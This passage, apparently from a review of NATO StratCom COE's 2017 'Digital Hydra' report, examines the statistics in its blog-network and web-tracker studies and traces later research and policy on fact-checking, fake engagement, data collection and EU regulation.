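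A fully connected network is much weaker evidence than it looks. Among 21 blogs there are

21 × 20 / 2 = 210

possible pairs. If all 21 blogs contained one link in common, for example to Facebook's home page or to the company that hosted them, that link alone would produce all 210 connections. The other 2,320 links could be completely different. The chapter does not say whether the researchers removed such routine links before drawing the network. Nor can every blog have shared the same hyperlinks, since the researchers had just identified blogs with links that no other blog used.

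The network could also be complete without any single link that every blog used. Suppose 200 of the links lead to popular pages about the region, and each blogger independently has a one-in-five chance of using each of them. Each of these links would appear on about four blogs on average. The chance that two particular blogs share none of the 200 is (1 − 0.2²)²⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. Across 210 pairs, the expected number of missing connections is about 0.06, so the network would be complete at least 94% of the time without any coordination. These numbers are only illustrative, but 200 is less than a tenth of the links in the study, and the blogs averaged almost 800 posts each.

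To find coordination, researchers would need to count the links each pair of blogs shares and compare that number with what chance would produce. One way to do this is to shuffle the data thousands of times, keeping the number of links on each blog and the number of blogs using each link the same. A pair that shares far more links in the real data than in almost all the shuffled versions deserves attention. Rare links and close timing should count for more, because two blogs that repeatedly post the same obscure link within minutes of each other are more suspicious than two that cite the same newspaper in the same year.

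The bloggers' shared interests could explain even a result well above chance, because people who write about Estonian politics will link to the same Estonian pages more often than a random shuffle predicts. The researchers would also need a comparison group of independent blogs on the same subject. Outsiders cannot easily do this work, because the report blurs the blogs' names in its published diagram to protect the bloggers' identities. The diagram does not establish whether the blogs were coordinated.

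### How trackers follow a reader

The second study examines what websites can learn about their visitors rather than what they publish. A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, usually with an identifying number. The browser sends it back on later visits, but only to the domain that set it. Many pages also load material from other companies, such as advertisements or sharing buttons. Each of these companies can set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie, and then recognise the browser on every other site that carries its code.

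Advertising networks use this to choose which advertisements people see. When a page has space for an advertisement, it directs the browser to a network. The network reads its cookie, looks up the data it holds on that browser and selects an advertisement, which the browser then fetches from the advertiser's server. A person who has visited a cooking website and a shop selling gluten-free food may next see an advertisement for gluten-free products. In the tracker chapter, Biteniece asked whether fake news sites collected the data needed to target political messages in the same way.

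Advertisements can also be a security risk, because an advertisement that looks like a picture can contain a program, and an advertiser can replace the file after the network has checked it. Biteniece describes this danger but did not search for malicious advertisements.

### The news sites in the eFP discussion

Biteniece collected 933 news sites that Twitter users linked to when discussing NATO's eFP deployment. The study classed 43.1% of them, or about 402, as fake news sites. It gives no rule for identifying fake sites, so other researchers cannot check the classification, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

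The 43.1% is the share of sites that were fake, and each site counts once, however many tweets linked to it. It does not mean that 43.1% of the links, or of the articles people read, came from fake sites.

The 933 sites sent data to 588 different third parties, 71 of which appeared mostly on fake sites. Fake and legitimate sites otherwise looked similar, and both used Google Analytics, DoubleClick, Google AdSense and Facebook Connect, though legitimate sites used more third-party services and a greater variety of them. Biteniece found no significant difference between the kinds of data collected by services that appeared mostly on fake sites and those that appeared mostly on legitimate ones. The data ranged from anonymous statistics to names and email addresses.

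Fake news sites could collect data for targeting, but so could ordinary newspapers, which had more trackers. Biteniece acknowledges that "we do not know if the collected data is used for targeted information activities".

Biteniece also tested whether sharing buttons reveal who a visitor is by buying a domain, installing the buttons found on fake news sites and examining the traffic. The buttons did not pass visitors' social media identities to the website's owner. Some did load services from other companies, and one button, Pluso, loaded seven advertising services. An owner could find out who was spreading an article more simply, and without a tracker, by pasting its address into Facebook's search and reading the list of people who had posted it.

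### Two suspicious services

Most of the services that were concentrated on fake sites turned out to be legitimate, but Biteniece singled out two. One was Artificial Computation Intelligence, which websites load through a file called acint.js. It described itself as an analytics service for large Russian-language sites, but Web of Trust, a website review service, associated it with spam and malicious links. When Biteniece installed the file on the test site, it loaded other third-party services and tried to load something from stat.sputnik.ru. The report gives the number of extra services as 13 in the text but lists 18 in an endnote, including Google's DoubleClick and several Russian advertising companies.

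Biteniece also linked acint.js to a Russian company called Sape, whose code had reportedly inserted the file into websites without their owners' knowledge. The source for this is a question on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. If it is right, the presence of acint.js is weak evidence of a site owner's intentions, because the owner of a fake news site, like its visitors, may not have known the file was there.

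The other service was MarketGid, an advertising network with similar complaints on Web of Trust. It loaded cookies from an advertising company and a news agency. Their cookies and MarketGid's own were all due to expire in 2038, which Biteniece considered unreasonable under EU privacy policy. The date may have been chosen for a technical reason, since January 2038 is the latest date that many older computer systems can store, and programmers often use it for cookies meant to last indefinitely. A cookie that lasts two decades still allows long-term tracking. MarketGid was also among the services that acint.js loaded, so the two findings are not fully independent.

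Both cases give good grounds for concern about privacy and security. Neither involves a political message that anyone aimed at a reader.

### The Fakeness Index

To find services worth examining, Biteniece gave each one a score from 0 to 1, the Fakeness Index. An endnote defines it as the ratio of a cookie's occurrences on fake sites to its occurrences on legitimate ones. Taken literally, that cannot be right, because a cookie found on ten fake sites and two legitimate ones would score 5. To stay between 0 and 1, the index must divide by the total:

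Fakeness Index = *F* / (*F* + *L*)

where *F* is the number of fake sites carrying the service and *L* the number of legitimate ones. The same cookie then scores 10/12, or 0.83. The 71 services "found mostly on fake sites" are those that scored at least 0.9.

The index ignores how common a service is. A service that appears on only one site must score either 0 or 1. A service placed at random on one of the 933 sites would have a 43.1% chance of landing on a fake site and scoring 1. So 165 such services would produce about 71 high scores by chance alone (165 × 0.431 ≈ 71), the same number the study found.

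This is an illustration, because Biteniece does not tabulate how many services appeared on one site, two sites or more. The index needs a minimum number of sites because the chance that a randomly placed service appears only on fake sites falls as the number of sites rises, to about 19% for two sites and 1.5% for five. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for Google's AdSense Asynchronous and acint.js, which each linked a whole cluster of fake sites in the study's network diagram.

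Google AdSense was common on both kinds of site, yet one version of it scored at least 0.9. A preference for one version seems more likely to reflect how small websites are built than any plan to deceive.

Language could have a similar effect. People discussed the deployment in several languages, and Russian-language sites have obvious reasons to use Russian advertising and analytics companies. If Russian-language sites were more common in the fake group, those companies would score highly even if they had no connection with false news. Comparing fake and legitimate sites of similar size in the same language would test this, but the study put all 933 sites into one calculation.

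## What did the report recommend, and what happened next?

Agarwal and colleagues rejected debunking, the most common remedy, before offering their own. In 2017 social media companies and private organisations were putting much of their effort into it. Bertolin and Sedova called it "at best, well intentioned but ineffective" and a dead end against organised campaigns. Yet the report's chapter on blogs tells readers to always check a story with fact-checking sites.

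The two chapters are compatible if fact-checks help the people who look them up but do little for everyone else. Later research has undermined the report's claim that corrections fail to change beliefs, but has mostly supported its claim that corrections cannot keep up with the volume of false stories.

### Do corrections change beliefs?

As evidence that corrections can make matters worse, the report cited a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In 2005 and 2006 they ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, and some versions included a passage correcting it. In two experiments the correction increased belief in the claim among students already inclined to accept it, which Nyhan and Reifler called a "backfire effect". The other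 three showed no such effect.

The report also relied on a 2017 study of Facebook by Fabiana Zollo and colleagues. Few users who saw unsubstantiated claims interacted with corrections, and those who did became more active in their own echo chamber afterwards. Bertolin and Sedova took this as a sign that their beliefs had hardened. But activity is a poor measure of belief, and the people who responded to corrections may already have been the most committed.

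Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised subjects, where backfire seemed most likely, but none of the corrections backfired. Nyhan, who came to agree, describes such effects as "extremely rare in practice" in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) and says that journalists had made far too much of the original result. Corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, although they work less well on real political issues and publication bias may exaggerate the benefit.

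The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, likewise concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. Debunking works best when it explains in detail why a claim is wrong. Even then, people often keep drawing inferences from the falsehood, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes. *Digital Hydra* used this "continued influence effect" to explain why Facebook's warnings did not work, but the effect weakens corrections without making them useless.

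The benefits can also fade. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports that fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a detectable effect two weeks later, while the effect of fact-checks about Covid-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks.

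### Can corrections keep up?

Most people who read a false story never see the correction. According to Nyhan, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 American election also read the fact-check. This supports the report's complaint that fact-checking tools reach the wrong audience. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) also treats reach and persuasion as separate problems, since a correction may circulate only among people who already agree with it, or opponents may share it to attack it.

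Community Notes, which X launched globally in December 2022, puts the correction under the post. Registered contributors propose short notes, and X displays those that enough other contributors rate as helpful. Field studies reviewed in *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) show that displayed notes reduce reposting on both sides of the political spectrum. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports a drop in reposts of nearly 50%, but adds that delays limit the overall benefit.

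*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found long delays in a sample of about 30,000 notes on health. The median time between a misleading post and its first note was 10.4 hours, and it took a further 7.2 hours for the note to receive a verdict. Almost 88% of the notes never collected enough ratings to get one. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 11.5% of all notes proposed on X are published.

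A rough calculation shows how much coverage matters. The overall cut in reposts of false material is

*c* × *s* × *e*

where *c* is the share of false posts that receive a note, *s* is the share of their reposts still to come when the note appears, and *e* is the reduction the note then causes. Suppose that 11.5% of false posts receive a note and that each note halves later reposts. If the notes appeared instantly, total reposts would fall by about 6%. If half the reposts had already happened, the fall would be about 3%. Even notes that stopped all further sharing could not remove more than 11.5%. The real figures will differ, because several people may propose notes on one post and some posts reach far more readers than others. But making each correction more persuasive does little good while most false posts have none.

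Partial coverage may also do harm. In experiments by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, which *Fact-check?* (2026) reviews, labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. If the same thing happens on social media, warnings on a few stories could make the many unchecked ones more believable. In other experiments, fact-checking and media-literacy interventions reduced trust in accurate information as well as in falsehoods.

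AI could ease the shortage of fact-checkers. X users now routinely ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post is true, without waiting for a volunteer to write a note, but someone must still think to ask. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that conversations with AI lowered belief in false claims but did not give people lasting skill at recognising them.

### Data awareness

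The report recommends data awareness, channel identification, dialogue with industry, and regulation. Under data awareness, Agarwal and colleagues wanted users to understand how companies track them and to know that algorithms can infer things they have never disclosed. They were especially concerned about soldiers, security personnel and civil servants.

The Centre's next volume, published in January 2019, showed why soldiers were a sensible priority. Its introduction refers to *Digital Hydra* as the previous year's study, but Bay and colleagues give the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, as the immediate reason for the new research. About 270,000 people had used a Facebook app that passed on their data and their friends' data, exposing an estimated 50 million Americans. Most of them had never used the app, so being careful with their own data would not have protected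 them.

For this research, Sebastian Bay and Biteniece's team spent three to four weeks preparing to play the adversary in the military exercise. They identified every member of certain units, found the exact locations of several battalions and learned about troop movements. They located individual participants to within about one kilometre, including soldiers from units essential to the mission. Every soldier they contacted directly gave away a phone number, an email address and pictures of equipment. The team also reported inducing "undesirable behaviour". They had aimed, among other things, to get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties, but they withheld the details for security reasons.

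Facebook stopped some of this activity. It removed the team's imitation of the armed forces' page. It also removed the team's other pages after two weeks, following reports from users. It suspended two of the four profiles impersonating real people within two hours and a third after a day. The fourth stayed up, as did an entirely invented profile and the closed groups. The armed forces also noticed, and once circulated a warning about a fake page.

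The researchers do not say how many soldiers they approached or how many complied, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. It also has little to do with the Hydra argument about quantity, because the team succeeded by learning about particular people and sending them messages that suited them. That fits the report's chapter on data collection much better than its account of mass-produced stories.

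The report on the experiment reached the US Senate in February 2019, according to Privacy International's *Tracking soldiers*. NATO StratCom COE later cited it in guidance for armed forces as evidence that an adversary needs neither great resources nor advanced cyber capabilities.

Teaching people about such risks may not change their behaviour. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* describes an hour-long, in-person media-literacy course in India that produced no measurable improvement in recognising misinformation. The result may not apply directly here, because protecting personal data is a different skill and armed forces can give orders as well as advice, but it is still a reason not to rely on a single lesson.

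### Channel identification

The second recommendation was to find the "backbone" of a campaign. Agarwal and colleagues thought this would help analysts decide whether a group of false stories was deliberate. They also urged Western analysts to study platforms they seldom used, including Russian and Arabic ones and those popular with younger people.

Biteniece took up part of this in the 2019 volume by collecting links to 16,757 images from Twitter, VK and Instagram, most of them from Russian-language discussion of NATO. Google's image-recognition software produced labels too general to reveal distinct topics. Terms from web pages showing the same images were more useful.

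One picture the Centre had already noticed shows what tracing can achieve. In May 2017 social media users shared a photograph of NATO soldiers buying a cartload of beer as supposed evidence of how the new troops in Latvia behaved. The photograph was two years older than the smear and had first appeared on Estonian sites. Tracing it disproved the story but did not show who had revived the picture or whether the people sharing it were working together.

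To answer those questions, researchers need data that only the platforms hold, and some of their access has been cut since 2017. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its main data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, and the detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. The act also covers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Researchers now have a stronger legal claim to data than they had in 2017. But they must still make a separate request for each platform, even though a campaign may depend mainly on links between platforms or on a small website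 that the access rules do not cover.

Investigators can also trace some payments. For the Centre's 2025 test of fake engagement, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments to companies that sold it. NATO StratCom COE reports that the unit could reliably trace only four, because the other six passed through services that pool many customers' money. The unit still estimated that one Russia-based seller had received about $265,000 in two years. These findings identify part of the business behind many campaigns, but not the customers who ordered them.

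### Dialogue with industry

Agarwal and colleagues compared disinformation to traffic offences. Drivers are responsible for their own conduct, but highway authorities can help the police make roads safer. Similarly, social media companies know the weaknesses of their platforms and should exchange information with governments. The report also recommended that these companies tighten their data-sharing policies and that browsers tell users who is tracking them.

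From 2019 the Centre tested the companies' promises. For *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) spent €300 on comments, likes, views and followers for 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. They bought from 11 Russian and five other European sellers and identified 18,739 accounts that delivered the engagement. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the engagement was still online. The researchers then reported a sample of the accounts, and more than 95% of these were still active after three weeks.

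Bay and Fredheim concluded that "Self-regulation is not working". They estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial, so they had tested the defences against a general market rather than political campaigns. They described the test as support for the EU's action plan against disinformation and the companies' voluntary Code of Practice. The test therefore only resembles *Digital Hydra*, especially as *Digital Hydra* had left false amplification to other studies.

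The latest test, which ran from September to November 2025, gave better but uneven results:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VK | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

NATO StratCom COE's main result is that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of fake accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. This is a simple average of the seven platforms, so VK counts as much as Facebook. Without VK and Bluesky, the average is about 40%, still a large improvement on 2024. NATO StratCom COE also gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.

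VK deleted almost all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Across the four platforms in the original test, an average of about 66% of fake engagement was still online in 2025, down from roughly 80% in 2019. This was a smaller improvement than the one in account removal.

The Centre also tested advertising, which is closer to the report's concern about targeted messages. It bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and set one up itself for X. Its advertisements received 206,234 views for €130. The Centre then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. Facebook and TikTok blocked almost all of them, but the Instagram advertisements received more than three times the number ordered.

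Some of the dialogue that the report wanted has taken place. The Centre discussed preliminary results with social media companies in December 2022 (NATO StratCom COE, 2023) and again in October 2024. After the 2025 test, only TikTok replied. It removed the fake activity from the posts the Centre had shown it but left similar activity on the others. Removing fake activity one reported post at a time has the same weakness as debunking one story at a time.

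### Regulation

Agarwal and colleagues wanted regulation to deter abuse, protect privacy and limit the deliberate spread of falsehoods. They placed much of their hope in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and expected it to give people back "ownership" of their data. They also warned that it would affect only companies that dealt directly with users, and not the data brokers that collect and sell personal information in the background.

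This warning was wrong about the law. The GDPR gives people rights over their data, such as conditional rights to have it erased or transferred, and these rights also apply to data held by brokers. Article 14 generally requires companies that obtain someone's data from another source to tell that person. The warning was more accurate about practice, since people can hardly exercise their rights against a broker they have never heard of. After the GDPR took effect, Bay and colleagues found that brokers such as Acxiom and Epsilon were still multibillion-dollar businesses and that most social media companies still let advertisers use outside data to target users.

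Third-party cookies, which many of the trackers in Biteniece's study used, are also still in use. EU law requires consent for cookies that a website does not strictly need. The report had cited Apple's limits on tracking in its Safari browser as a good example. In 2020, Apple began blocking all third-party cookies in Safari by default. Google said the same year that it would remove them from Chrome, but it postponed the change several times and decided in 2025 to keep them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the cookie rules.

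The EU has gone further with platforms and advertising. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. It also bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as political opinions. Since October 2025, a separate regulation has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertising online. This rule comes closest to addressing the danger Biteniece described, although covert advertisers may ignore it.

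These laws resemble what the report recommended, but many governments and campaigners wanted similar rules, so the resemblance does not show that the report influenced the laws. The laws have also not ended the sale of fake engagement, which the Centre could still buy from ten sellers in 2025. Bay and Fredheim had recommended regulating the sellers as well as the platforms.

### NATO since 2017

NATO has since adopted an official definition of disinformation. By July 2020, it defined the term as the deliberate creation and dissemination of false or manipulated information with the intent to deceive or mislead. This is close to the dictionary definition in *Digital Hydra*, but "manipulated" also covers genuine material that someone has altered or rearranged to mislead.

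In October 2024 NATO published an approach to "information threats", a broader term that covers coordinated manipulation as well as false stories. The approach divides the work into understanding threats, preventing them, containing and mitigating them, and recovering afterwards. This fits the advice in the report's conclusions to think beyond single stories. But NATO still debunks individual claims, publishing point-by-point replies to what Russia says about the alliance.

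Here too, the connection with the 2017 report is a resemblance. The Centre's more recent work is easier to trace in policy debates. EPDE (2026), a European network of election observers, cites the Centre's *Beyond Spam Bots* in a policy brief on the manipulation of online conversations. Its main concern is artificial amplification by systems built on large language models.
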